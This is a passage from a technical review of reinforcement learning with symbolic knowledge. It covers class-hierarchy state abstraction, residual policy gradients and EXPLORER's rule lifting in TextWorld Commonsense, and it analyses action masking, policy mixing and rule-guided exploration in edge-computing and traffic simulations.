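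$$\phi_i(s) = \{\mathrm{up}_i(x) \mid x \in s\}$$

Here $\mathrm{up}_i(x)$ is the parent of $x$ if $x$ lies at depth $L+1-i$, and $x$ itself otherwise.

Suppose one branch of the tree runs from entity to food to fruit to apple, and another from entity to clothing to shirt. The state {apple, shirt} becomes {fruit, shirt} after the first step, {food, clothing} after the second and {entity} after the third. The state {orange, shirt} also becomes {fruit, shirt} after the first step, so anything the agent has learned about that abstract state now applies to oranges. After the third step, all states look alike and the agent can learn nothing useful from them. The best level lies in between and may differ for food and clothes.

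### When merging states is safe

An agent cannot always safely merge states just because they call for the same action. Li, Walsh and Littman analysed five criteria for merging states in 2006, and Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. If every action has the same optimal value in the merged states (the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards), both planning and Q-learning find a policy that is also optimal in the original problem. If the states share only their best action and its value, planning still works. Q-learning may never settle on fixed values in this case, though its preferred actions are still optimal. If the states share only the best action, both methods can fail to find an optimal policy.

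For example, an agent stands in a hallway with an apple. It can enter the kitchen for no immediate reward or the bathroom for a reward of 1. In either room it can put the apple down, which ends the game, or wait for a reward of −1. Putting the apple down earns 10 in the kitchen and nothing in the bathroom, but it is the best action in both, so the agent merges the two rooms. The merged room has a single value $v$. Entering the bathroom now seems to be worth $1 + \gamma v$ and entering the kitchen only $\gamma v$, so the agent chooses the bathroom. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it earns a return of 1 instead of the 9 it would have earned in the kitchen.

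Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still succeed in such cases. Comparing whole games would show that those ending in the kitchen have higher returns, even if the agent cannot tell the rooms apart once inside. Höpner and colleagues' method is a form of policy search.

Two real objects rarely have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore ask how much an agent can lose if the optimal values of each action differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between merged states. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

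$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the optimal policy and $V^{\phi}$ the value of the best policy for the abstract problem when the agent uses it in the original one. The highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can reach 100, and the values have to agree to within 0.005 before the bound guarantees anything. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it permits a loss of 20. This is a worst case, and actual losses can be far smaller. But abstraction can also do real harm, as Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) show in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* with pathological examples.

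Using a class hierarchy to handle an unfamiliar object assumes that members of a class have similar optimal values in the task at hand. This can't be checked in advance, because the optimal values for the unfamiliar object are unknown. The people who built the hierarchy did not have the task in mind, so it may group objects that the agent should treat differently. For example, a clean shirt and a dirty shirt are both shirts, but one belongs in the wardrobe and the other in the washing machine.

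### Learning at every level at once

Höpner and colleagues do not assume that any particular level is safe. They give the agent the whole series of states, from the original $s_1$ to the most abstract $s_n$, with a separate neural network for each. Every network assigns a score to each action. The simplest way to combine them is to add the scores and convert the totals into probabilities with the softmax function:

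$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{NN}_{\theta_i}(s_i)\Big)$$

The weakness of this summed policy is that training does not determine which network supplies the scores. Suppose the agent must put an apple in either the fridge or the wardrobe. To choose the fridge with 95% probability, it needs a gap of 2.94 between the two total scores. If the object-level network supplies the entire gap, the agent does well in training but learns nothing about oranges. If the object-level and fruit-level networks each supply half, the fruit-level network gives an orange a gap of only 1.47, which corresponds to an 81% probability of choosing the fridge. The object-level network, which was not trained on oranges, then adds arbitrary scores.

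The residual policy gradient changes how the networks learn. For each level $i$, it defines a policy that uses only that level and the more abstract ones:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=i}^{n} \mathrm{NN}_{\theta_k}(s_k)\Big)$$

An ordinary policy gradient adjusts all parameters to make actions with a high return $G$ more likely under the final policy. The residual version adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of each network only to improve its own $\pi_i$:

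$$\nabla J_{res} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)\, G\Big]$$

The most abstract network therefore has to do as well as it can alone, and each network below it learns a correction. Because of the derivative of the softmax, the update to the score of the chosen action is proportional to $1 - \pi_i(a)$. If the fruit-level policy already chooses the fridge with 95% probability, the object-level network receives only 5% of the full update and learns very little about apples. Under the summed policy, all levels receive the same update and share the credit.

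The agent still learns at a lower level when the higher-level classes are too general. The network that receives only "entity" cannot distinguish apples from shirts, so the levels below must learn most of the policy. If bananas, unlike other fruit, belong in a bowl, the fruit-level policy is wrong about them, and the object-level network receives a large update that lets it learn the exception. The method is an approximation because the experience comes from the full policy $\pi$ and not from each $\pi_i$.

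In a one-step toy problem with an artificial class tree, both methods learned as fast and generalised as well as an agent given the correct class directly. Höpner and colleagues then assigned a random best action to half of the objects, regardless of class. Both methods could still learn the training objects individually, but they did worse on new objects, and the drop was larger for the summed policy. The residual method also did better when the lowest classes had only one member each.

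### A household game with unseen objects

The main test uses TextWorld Commonsense, a set of text games that Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*. The agent reads a description of a room and has to put objects where people would normally keep them, such as dirty underpants in the washing machine. It earns a point for each correct placement and has at most 50 steps. The games use 190 kinds of object, or 872 counting variants with adjectives such as "dirty" or "red". Two-thirds of the objects appear in training, and one set of test games uses only the remaining third. Human players came close to the minimum number of steps.

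Murugesan and colleagues first gave their agent facts from ConceptNet, a large commonsense knowledge graph. In games of medium difficulty, the agent's score fell from 0.78 of the available points with familiar objects to 0.56 with unseen ones. A text-only agent's score fell by the same amount, from 0.74 to 0.52. One reason may be that the needed facts are hard to find. Only 12% of the correct placements match a single ConceptNet triple, and others require a chain such as cap, head, hat, hat rack. When the researchers selected the relevant facts by hand and used word vectors trained on ConceptNet, the score with unseen objects was 0.84.

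Höpner and colleagues adapted the games to suit classes by using many objects per class and raising the number of training games from 5 to 90. Each game had two rooms, two objects to move and three already in place. All agents used word vectors trained partly on ConceptNet. The table gives the average share of available points and the number of steps over ten runs.

| Agent | Reward, familiar objects | Reward, unseen objects | Steps, unseen objects |
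|---|---|---|---|
| No classes | 0.91 | 0.85 | 29.4 |
| Location facts from ConceptNet | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.7 |
| Extra vectors trained on the WordNet hierarchy | 0.83 | 0.75 | 33.9 |
| WordNet classes, summed policy | 0.88 | 0.87 | 26.2 |
| WordNet classes, residual method | 0.93 | 0.94 | 24.0 |
| Hand-made classes, residual method | 0.96 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

WordNet is a dictionary-like database that, among other things, arranges nouns into a hierarchy of classes and subclasses. Using these classes and the residual method, the agent did as well on unseen objects as on familiar ones. The improvement from 0.85 to 0.94 is unlikely to be chance, because it is large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02). With the summed policy, learning collapsed in some runs, and the standard deviation on unseen objects was 0.17. How the agent receives the hierarchy also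 matters, because vectors trained on the same hierarchy made performance worse.

The hand-made classes are closer to an upper limit than to a realistic alternative, because the researchers grouped objects by how the game treated and rewarded them, so the classes already contained part of the answer. The agent without classes also did fairly well, scoring 0.85, presumably because its word vectors place similar objects near one another. WordNet classes saved up to 20 of 100 training episodes, but each step took longer to compute, and both agents reached the same reward after equal computing time.

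### When the hierarchy misleads the agent

The same method did badly with two other knowledge graphs. DBpedia, which derives its facts from Wikipedia, matched 146 of the 148 objects in the game, as WordNet did. But many of the matches were wrong, so the agent merged unrelated objects. Counting the matched objects would not have revealed this problem.

ConceptNet often gives an object several superclasses. An airplane, for instance, is an aircraft, a heavier-than-air craft and a fixed-wing aircraft. Höpner and colleagues averaged the vectors of all superclasses, so two objects that shared one superclass but differed in the others could have very different vectors. The learner then had no clear sign that the objects belonged together. Both graphs slowed learning, especially with the residual method. One would expect this, because with that method the agent learns from the classes first and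 must later undo what it learned from bad ones.

In Wordcraft, a game that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2020, the classes were accurate enough but fitted the task poorly. The agent has to choose ingredients that combine into a target object, following recipes it may not have encountered. One recipe makes an airplane from a bird and something like a machine. When the agent started with random vectors for all objects, WordNet classes improved its choices for unseen targets. But GloVe vectors, which reflect how words occur together in text, did better than classes, and adding classes to them did not improve generalisation further. Most recipes depend on loose associations, which GloVe vectors capture better than a class tree does.

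When training included only 10% of the possible targets instead of 80%, all agents did worse and their ranking changed, with the agent that relied on GloVe vectors alone doing worst. Höpner and colleagues suggest that word vectors contain many coincidental patterns, which a policy can exploit in a small training set but not beyond it. Classes leave out most of this detail, but they can be too broad. For the airplane recipe, the agent had learned to look for a vertebrate and a machine, and "vertebrate" includes trout as well as birds.

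### Apples, oranges and a rotten apple

The residual method stores habits and exceptions alike in network weights, where they are hard to inspect. An agent that Basu, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) present in *EXPLORER* learns explicit rules instead. A neural network explores the game, and after each episode a second program looks for rules that explain which actions earned points. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the successes and exclude the failures. Suppose the agent earns a point by putting an apple in the fridge. The program learns:

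```
insert(X, fridge) <- apple(X).
```

In the next game there is an orange, `o1`. The rule does not apply, because nothing makes `o1` an apple. EXPLORER then uses WordNet to lift the rule, which means replacing a specific class by a more general one. If it replaces "apple" with "fruit", the rule covers the orange as well. Later the agent finds a rotten apple, `a2`, puts it in the fridge and gets no point. It adds an exception:

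```
insert(X, fridge) <- fruit(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) <- rotten(X).
```

`ab` stands for "abnormal". For the orange, the reasoner tries to prove `ab(o1)`, which requires the fact `rotten(o1)`. It finds no such fact, so it concludes that the orange goes in the fridge. For the apple, it can prove `ab(a2)`, so the rule does not apply. A rotten orange would also stay out of the fridge, although the agent has never come across one. EXPLORER accepts an exception only if it covers fewer examples than the rule, so that the rule still describes the normal case.

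An exception blocks only the rule that contains it. Basu and colleagues show the exception on the original apple rule, but their program also uses lifted rules. If the lifted fruit rule lacked the `not ab(X)` clause, it would still send the rotten apple to the fridge, even with the apple rule blocked.

### Why ordinary OWL cannot express the default

A rule such as "fruit goes in the fridge unless something is wrong with it" is a default. The agent may first learn only that `a2` is an apple and conclude that it belongs in the fridge. When it then learns that the apple is rotten, it has to withdraw that conclusion. Logics that allow this are called non-monotonic. Standard OWL is monotonic, so new facts can add conclusions but never remove any.

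An engineer can write the default in OWL in two ways, both unsatisfactory. The first is to state that all fruit belongs in the fridge and that no rotten thing does, but then the rotten apple makes the knowledge base contradictory. The second is to state that fruit that is not rotten belongs in the fridge. This is consistent, but under the open-world assumption it applies only to fruit known not to be rotten, which excludes most of the fruit in the house.

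EXPLORER avoids both problems with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which `not ab(X)` holds whenever the program fails to prove `ab(X)`. This limits closed-world reasoning to one condition. It is safe in the household game because the name of a rotten apple includes the word "rotten". The same rule would treat every hidden fault as absent if the agent relied on a camera that could not see the underside of an apple.

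### How far to lift a rule

Lifting can go too far. An apple is a fruit, a fruit is part of a plant, and a plant is a living thing, but living things in general do not belong in the fridge. Basu and colleagues choose the class with a measure called information gain. It compares how often a rule succeeds before and after the program adds a candidate class as a condition:

$$\mathrm{gain} = t \,\log_2\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

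Here $a_0$ is the share of successes among the examples the rule covers without the class, $a_1$ is the same share with the class, and $t$ is the number of successes the rule covers both with and without it.

Suppose the agent has put an apple, a pear and a carton of milk in the fridge, and has failed with a shirt, a plate, a book and a bag of flour. A rule without conditions covers three successes and four failures, so $a_0 = 3/7$. Adding "fruit" leaves two successes and no failures, for a gain of $2 \times \log_2(7/3) = 2.44$. Adding "food" leaves three successes and one failure, the flour, for a gain of $3 \times \log_2(7/4) = 2.42$. Adding "physical object" excludes nothing, so its gain is 0. The program chooses "fruit" by a narrow margin. If the agent had not yet tried the flour, "food" would have had a gain of 3 and "fruit" a gain of 2, and the agent would have tried to put the flour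 in the fridge next.

So the measure depends on having the right failures to learn from. With no failures, both shares equal 1 and every class scores 0, so the formula cannot distinguish "fruit" from "physical object". Basu and colleagues acknowledge that EXPLORER sometimes has no negative examples, so as a safeguard it never looks more than two or three levels above the object.

The rules EXPLORER learned in one set of games were mostly sensible, such as putting headgear on the hat rack and dairy products in the fridge, but it also learned to put any "structure" in the fridge. When several rules apply, EXPLORER chooses by a confidence score, which was 0.6 for the structure rule and 1.8 for the headgear rule. The score is the rule's success rate, plus, for lifted rules, a bonus of up to 1 for being close to the object in WordNet. Rules about specific objects get no bonus, so they never score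 above 1. A lifted rule with a success rate of 60% and a bonus of 0.6 therefore outranks a specific rule that has never failed, even though the specific rule is normally more reliable.

### EXPLORER's results with unseen objects

Basu and colleagues generated their own games with TextWorld Commonsense. Easy games had one to three objects in one room, medium games had four or five objects in one or two rooms, and hard games had either more objects or more rooms. The text-only agent is the same type of network that EXPLORER uses to explore, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The scores below are for unseen objects.

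| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only network | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| EXPLORER, no lifting | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| EXPLORER, lifting to every class up to three levels | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| EXPLORER, information gain, up to two levels | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| EXPLORER, information gain, up to three levels | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

On hard games, the best version of EXPLORER scored 0.83 against 0.30 for the network. More than half of this gain (from 0.30 to 0.63) came without WordNet. Some learned rules, such as that used things go in the trash can, concern properties rather than kinds of object, so they apply unchanged to unseen objects. Lifting added the remaining 0.20. Information gain, meant to prevent excessive generalisation, made little difference here, since lifting to every nearby class did about as well or better.

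On medium games, no version of EXPLORER scored above 0.64, while the network scored 0.73. Basu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar locations. Some test games had a clothes drier where training games had a clothes line, and lifting the names of locations produced many false matches because such words are already high in WordNet's hierarchy. Unfamiliar locations can't fully explain the gap, because EXPLORER also trailed the network by at least 0.06 on medium games with familiar objects. Oddly, the version without lifting also did much worse on medium games than on hard ones. EXPLORER consults the network only when no rule applies or a rule proposes an impossible action. Giving rules this priority can make an agent worse when the rules are poor.

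A better network may help. Basu and colleagues also combined EXPLORER with BiKE, a neural agent that uses a graph of the game state and a graph of commonsense facts. The combination did better than BiKE alone at all three difficulty levels, with the largest margins on unseen objects. It also beat BiKE combined with case-based reasoning. Basu and colleagues give these results only as bar charts. They did not test the combination without lifting, so WordNet's contribution is unclear.

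The case-based agent in *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues, 2021) is a rival approach that generalises across objects without a class hierarchy. It stores actions that led to a reward, together with their context. In a new situation, it retrieves the most similar context and substitutes the current objects into the stored action, so "insert apple into fridge" can become "insert orange into fridge". If the result is not a valid action, the neural agent chooses instead.

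To find similar contexts, the agent turns each one into a vector and rounds each part of it to the nearest of a fixed set of learned vectors. It treats contexts that round to the same code as the same, which amounts to a learned state abstraction. When Atzeni and colleagues removed the rounding, the agent used all 50 steps on hard games with unseen objects, compared with 45.9 for the full version. In their tests, adding case-based reasoning to BiKE raised its score on such games from 0.23 to 0.40, and on easy ones from 0.83 to 0.93. These numbers are not comparable with EXPLORER's because the two groups used different games.

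### Later uses of the games and the ideas

The household games have since been used to test language models, which learn much of the relevant knowledge from text. *TextWorldExpress* (2022), a much faster version of the games, still described an external knowledge base as necessary for doing well with unseen objects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), a language model had little difficulty with the easy games before any training on them but struggled with the medium ones. *STARLING* (2024) improved a learning agent's scores at all levels by first training it on 75 other games written with the help of a language model.

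In *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026) let an engineer define abstract states as logical conditions, then apply Q-learning to those states. In a world of three blocks, three conditions (all blocks on the table, a tower of two, or a tower of three) can replace 13 concrete states. If the goal is a tower in a particular order, this abstraction is unsafe because it merges the correct tower with five wrong ones, so the conditions must also include the goal. With suitable conditions, the agents learned good policies from far fewer samples in the blocks world and in MiniGrid. Bankosegger and colleagues leave transfer to unseen tasks for future work.

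The agent in *AGEL-Comp* (2026) generalises from a single bad experience. If it loses health at a place with a fire and a coin, it searches its memory for a nearly identical situation in which it was unharmed. By comparing the two, it identifies the fire as the cause. If its background knowledge also classifies fire as harmful, it can infer the rule that all harmful things cause damage. The comparison helps the agent identify the right object, but it does not test how broad the rule should be. If the agent also knew that fire is bright, the same experience would support "bright things cause damage" equally well.

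In *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads past records and proposes rules about types of thing, and a program checks these proposals against an ontology and the available evidence. In one test, an agent makes repairs in a simulated factory. The records might show that replacing machine A fixed a mismatch between its planned and actual product, and the agent has to recognise the same problem in machine B. OntoAct made all of these repairs. A comparison agent with rules in ordinary language made between 86% and 100% of them, depending on the size of the factory, so stating the rules formally added little here. OntoAct's advantage was much larger when the agent had to link several incidents into a chain of causes. In the largest factories, it made 82% of these repairs, and the comparison agent made 24%.

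OntoAct also treats missing information differently from EXPLORER. A condition can be true, false or unknown, and an unknown condition does not by itself block an action. Before a repair, though, the agent must confirm its explanation of the fault, and it can make further observations to do so. In the kitchen, such an agent would not assume that an apple is sound just because nobody had called it rotten, and would check it first if the answer mattered. Conditions can also be too restrictive. When Lee and colleagues examined the poor results of another rule-learning agent, NeSyC, in a survival game, they found that its learned conditions repeatedly blocked its plans and left it waiting.

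## Rules that exclude or favour actions

After an agent classifies a vehicle as an ambulance or an orange as a fruit, it still has to choose an action. EXPLORER always tries its rules before its neural network. Other designs share the decision between the rules and the learned policy. Masking removes an action before the policy chooses. An override lets the policy choose, then replaces the choice if it breaks a rule. Guided exploration makes some actions more likely while the agent is learning. Ranking uses the rules to pick among actions that the policy favours.

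### Setting a probability to zero

Let $m(s,a)$ be 0 if a rule forbids action $a$ in state $s$, and 1 otherwise. The masked policy is then

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the probability left over after masking, and dividing by it makes the total 1 again. Suppose a phone can send a computing task to any of four servers:

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D |
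|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mask when A is full | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mask when A, B and C are full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the mask removes A, B is still three times as likely as D, so the mask does not change the relative probabilities of the remaining servers. When only D remains, the agent has to choose it, although the learned policy rated it lowest. If D is full too, the formula divides by zero, so the engineer has to provide a fallback such as running the task on the phone.

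An engineer could instead let the agent try invalid actions and penalise it for them. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) found that this works badly when there are many invalid actions. Penalised agents sometimes struggled to find even their first reward, while masking continued to work well. Agents trained with a mask also still behaved usefully after the experimenters removed it.

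Masking also helps in rare situations. An agent that has not yet reached a door may try "open" in many places, fail each time, and learn to avoid it. Because a neural network shares features between states, the agent may then also avoid "open" at the first door it reaches. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that training without a mask can exponentially suppress valid actions in states the agent has not visited. A mask that forbids "open" where there is no door prevents the failed attempts that would lower the action's probability.

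An override gives the same immediate protection but complicates learning. If the traffic controller chooses Keep and the override executes Switch, the controller must credit the result to Switch. Otherwise it learns that Keep clears the way for ambulances, and it will continue to depend on the override.

### Masks in an edge-computing simulation

In edge computing, phones and other devices send demanding tasks to servers close by. Ghanadbashi simulated ten such servers and 10, 25 or 50 users, who moved according to data recorded at a subway station in Seoul. Their tasks came from health care, internet calls, entertainment and data collection. The baseline was DDPG, one of the algorithms from the heating experiments, and each setting had ten runs. One mask excluded servers that were too far from the user. Another excluded full servers, with a rule that, without its conditions about the user's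 task, reads:

```
requestFrom(?u, ?s), hasServerLimit(?s, ?l), hasServerWorkload(?s, ?w),
isEqualTo(?l, ?w)
   -> isUnavailableFor(?s, ?u)
```

The table gives the average change relative to DDPG alone.

| Users | Distant servers masked: tasks processed | Distant servers masked: tasks failed | Full servers masked: tasks processed | Full servers masked: tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +23% | −50% | +8% | −88% |
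| 25 | +16% | −29% | +8% | −83% |
| 50 | +9% | −11% | +7% | −47% |

The distance mask's gains were statistically significant in all nine combinations of user numbers and task mixes. Both masks prevented a smaller share of failures with 50 users, which the servers' limited capacity helps to explain. Together, the servers could process 25 tasks at once: two could process four each, three could process three, three could process two, and two could process only one. When 50 users compete for these places, a mask can stop the agent from choosing a full server, but there may be no free server to choose instead.

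DDPG could have learned to avoid full servers, since the observation included their workload. The simulations were short, at 25 steps of 1,500 seconds each, so part of the gain from masking may reflect how little time DDPG had to learn. The comparison therefore supports masking as a way to reduce training. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen events, because full and distant servers were an ordinary part of the environment.

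OntoDeM's guidelines also treat masking mainly as a way to simplify exploration, and recommend it when the number of available actions exceeds a threshold. But a junction controller with only two actions may still need a mask if one of them can cause a collision.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when its data are unusual. Suppose a rule excludes a server when its workload equals its limit. If a server with a limit of four somehow receives a fifth task, the rule doesn't fire and the overloaded server becomes available again. Changing "equals" to "is greater than or equal to" would fix this. A missing workload is harder to handle, because the rule cannot fire without one and the mask permits the server by default. An engineer could reverse the default by allowing only servers with proven spare capacity, but a failed monitor would then exclude a working server. Permitting actions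 by default causes an occasional failure in computing tasks, but it could kill people if the action produces conflicting green lights, which Ghanadbashi gives as an example of something to mask.

### Ranking servers and tasks

Ranking actions is less strict than excluding them. In OntoDeM, the learned policy selects a set of candidate actions, then rules determine which candidate has priority. For example, if the policy selects servers A and B and only B belongs to the user's security group, the agent chooses B. With this rule, the number of tasks processed in accordance with the security requirement rose by 82% in the simple scenarios and 78% in the medium ones. The baseline was not given this rule, and its reward counted processed tasks regardless of security group, so the gain measures how well the agent followed the rule.

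Ranking depends on the policy including the right action among its candidates. In an unforeseen event, the policy may rate that action too low to include it. Making every action a candidate avoids this problem, but then the rules, rather than the policy, determine the choice wherever they apply.

The edge-computing experiments also belong to OnCertain, an earlier model from Ghanadbashi's research meant to help software cope with rare events. It contains most of OntoDeM's methods for improving observations and choosing actions, but does not create new goals. Some of its rules ordered tasks before the agent assigned servers to them. When health-care tasks went first, their failures fell by 67% to 80%, depending on the task mix. When urgent tasks went first, failures among the most urgent fell by 44% to 75%, and total failures fell by 33%. In the hardest mix, however, failures in the next most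 urgent group rose by 33%. When capacity is limited, a priority rule partly moves failures from one group to another, and the engineer decides which group will have more of them.

These tests did not include a first encounter either. Health care made up 5% to 20% of tasks throughout. In OnCertain's traffic simulation, the "rare" events were five ambulances, fuel trucks or trailers every two minutes.

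The ranking test in simulated Dublin traffic is also hard to interpret. Average waiting time over all vehicles fell by 9%, from 130 to 118 seconds, and fuel trucks improved as much as ordinary vehicles. Ambulances, which the rule was supposed to favour, waited about 11% less, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than their priority.

### Mixing two policies

OntoDeM can also choose at random between the rules and the learned policy. The weight $\alpha(t)$ is the probability of following the ontology's policy at time $t$:

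$$\pi(a \mid s) = \alpha(t)\,\pi_{\text{Onto}}(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha(t))\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s)$$

Ghanadbashi computes $\alpha(t)$ from how often unforeseen events have occurred so far. If one has occurred every two minutes, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The thesis gives no general formula. The example would fit events per minute, but an event every 30 seconds would then give a weight of 2, so the formula must at least cap the weight.

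The larger problem is that the rules have the least influence on the first unforeseen event, for which the learned policy is least prepared, and the most after a series of events that the policy has had a chance to learn from. Suppose an ambulance stops at a red light, the rules call for Switch with certainty, and the learned policy gives Switch a probability of 0.1. If this is the first unforeseen event, $\alpha$ is presumably zero and the probability of Switch stays at 0.1. With a decision every five seconds and the same probabilities each time, the controller takes 45 seconds on average to switch. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability is 0.55 and the average delay falls to about four seconds.

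OntoDeM uses the mixed policy when the current reward leaves its expected range or the current observation becomes important enough, as it might when an ambulance arrives. But these triggers only activate the mixture, and the weight $\alpha$ still depends on the past. A simple repair would be to set $\alpha$ close to 1 whenever a trusted emergency rule fires and close to 0 otherwise. This would also avoid giving the rules half of all decisions during a quiet hour just because the previous hour was eventful.

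Ghanadbashi tested rule-guided exploration in Dublin with accidents that closed roads at random places. Average waiting time fell by 13%, from 141 to 123 seconds. Like the other Dublin results, this is an average over all training runs, so it does not show what happened at the first closure. The statistical support is also uncertain, because the four p-values listed for road closures are identical to those for a different test on undetected vehicles, which suggests a copying error.

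### Guidance that fades during training

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules as advice that the learner can eventually stop relying on. Its method, SR-DQN, modifies a deep Q-network with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. An ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value $Q$. Training begins with $\varepsilon = 1$ and gradually lowers it.

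In SR-DQN, a reasoner first determines which actions the rules suggest in the current state. The engineer sets a confidence $\rho$ in the rules, here 0.8. When the agent explores, each suggested action has a weight of $\rho$ and every other action a weight of $1-\rho$. With five actions, one of them suggested, that action has a probability of

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 4 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

and each of the others 0.125. If the rules suggest nothing, all actions are equally likely, as usual.

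The rules also affect the choice when the agent is not exploring. It multiplies each estimated value by a factor that depends on the action's weight $w_a$:

$$Q'(s,a) = (1 + \varepsilon\, w_a)\,Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the network estimates a value of 0.40 for the suggested action and 0.50 for another. With $\varepsilon$ close to 1, the adjusted values are about 0.72 and 0.60, so the agent takes the suggested action. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ they are 0.50 and 0.53, so it takes the other action.

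Multiplying the estimates works as intended only when they are positive. If the estimates are −0.40 for the suggested action and −0.50 for the other, the adjusted values early in training are about −0.72 and −0.60, so the agent chooses the other action even though both the rule and its own estimate favour the suggested one. This problem did not arise in the tests because their rewards were never negative, but the traffic controller's reward is negative whenever total waiting time rises. Adding a bonus to suggested actions would be safer for that controller.

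Veronese and colleagues took rules that programs had learned on small tasks in earlier work and tested them on larger tasks. In OfficeWorld, a 9-by-12 grid, the rules described how to fetch coffee and take it to the office, or how to visit rooms A and B. The harder tasks required the agent to deliver mail as well as coffee, or to visit room C as well as A and B. In DoorKey, the agent sees only part of the grid and must pick up a key of the right colour, open a door and reach a goal. The rules came from a 5-by-5 grid with one key, and the tests used 8-by-8 grids with one, two or four keys and 16-by-16 grids with one or two.

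The rules were incomplete, as none covered room C. They were also sometimes misleading, because they directed the agent to the office once it had coffee, even if it still had to collect the mail.

The comparison included a plain DQN and a DQN with a reward machine, which gives extra reward for completing parts of a task. Each method was run five times on each task. In both OfficeWorld tasks, SR-DQN had the highest average return at the end of training. In the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid with one key, all three methods did about equally well. With two or four keys, SR-DQN's return was more than twice that of the plain DQN, and in the 16-by-16 grids it was the only method with an acceptable return. All three did poorly with four keys in the largest grid, a setting that Veronese and colleagues left out of their main results. Applying the rules added 1% to 5% to the running time.

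Further tests on the 8-by-8 grid with four keys examined the two uses of the rules separately. Adjusting the estimated values gave almost the full benefit by itself. Guided exploration produced faster gains at the very beginning but a smaller improvement overall. Confidence close to 1 made the agent worse, as one would expect with rules from a simpler task. Confidence of 0.5 or less also made it worse. This follows from the formula, which gives all actions equal weights at 0.5 and makes the rules count against the actions they suggest below that.

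The baselines may have been at a slight disadvantage. Veronese and colleagues tuned the plain DQN only on the easier tasks, but chose SR-DQN's schedule for lowering $\varepsilon$ by experiment. Of the schedules they compared in DoorKey, the one they chose also performed best on one of the test grids.

The harder tasks are described as unseen, which is true for the rules, but the neural networks trained on each harder task before producing their final results, for 250,000 steps in OfficeWorld and 3 to 10 million in DoorKey. The experiments therefore show better sample efficiency with rules from simpler tasks, but they do not test generalisation to an event that occurs only after training.

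SR-DQN may not help much with such an event, because its rules influence what the network learns only in situations that occur during training. If no ambulance appears then, the ambulance rule never fires and the network learns nothing from it. The rules also lose most of their direct influence by the end of training. In OfficeWorld, where $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.05, a suggested action outranks the best alternative only if its estimated value is within about 3% of that alternative's.

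### A proposed safeguard

An ontology could instead check every action just before the agent takes it. *Towards a neurosymbolic approach based on Anticipatory Learning Classifier Systems and Ontologies* (Orhand and Ayadi, 2025) proposes this for agents that learn readable rules, each with a condition, an action and an expected effect. The agent submits its intended action and the expected effect to the ontology, which returns "valid", "preferred", "rejected" or "suggestion", with a reason and, for a suggestion, an alternative action.

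In one example, an agent explores a maze with a dangerous cell that looks like any other and gives no negative reward. The agent could never learn from experience to avoid this cell, but the ontology lists it as dangerous. When the agent plans to go north into it, the ontology returns north-east as an alternative. The check relies on the agent's own prediction of where a move will lead. If the floor has become slippery and a move north-east now ends in the northern cell, the check will allow a dangerous move. The safety rule also accepts any cell not known to be dangerous. This closed-world reasoning fails if the list of dangers is incomplete.

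The safeguard is only a design so far. The same paper reports a successful test of an improved learner on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, but the experiment used no ontology and so did not test the safeguard. Earlier versions of the learner favoured actions that changed what the agent perceived, which was a handicap when the goal was to keep things steady. Orhand and Ayadi removed this bias from a learner that could also handle uncertain outcomes, and it then solved the task in all 30 runs.

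Orhand and Ayadi also warn that an agent must be able to carry on if the ontology rejects every action. The same problem occurs when a mask excludes every action and leaves no probability to divide. It is most likely in unusual situations, where several rules that normally apply separately may apply at once.

### Strict rules and exceptional events

The main advantage of a mask is that it doesn't depend on the agent having experienced a state before. For example, a rule against conflicting green lights works in a traffic pattern the controller has never encountered, as long as the facts it relies on are correct and its assumptions still hold.

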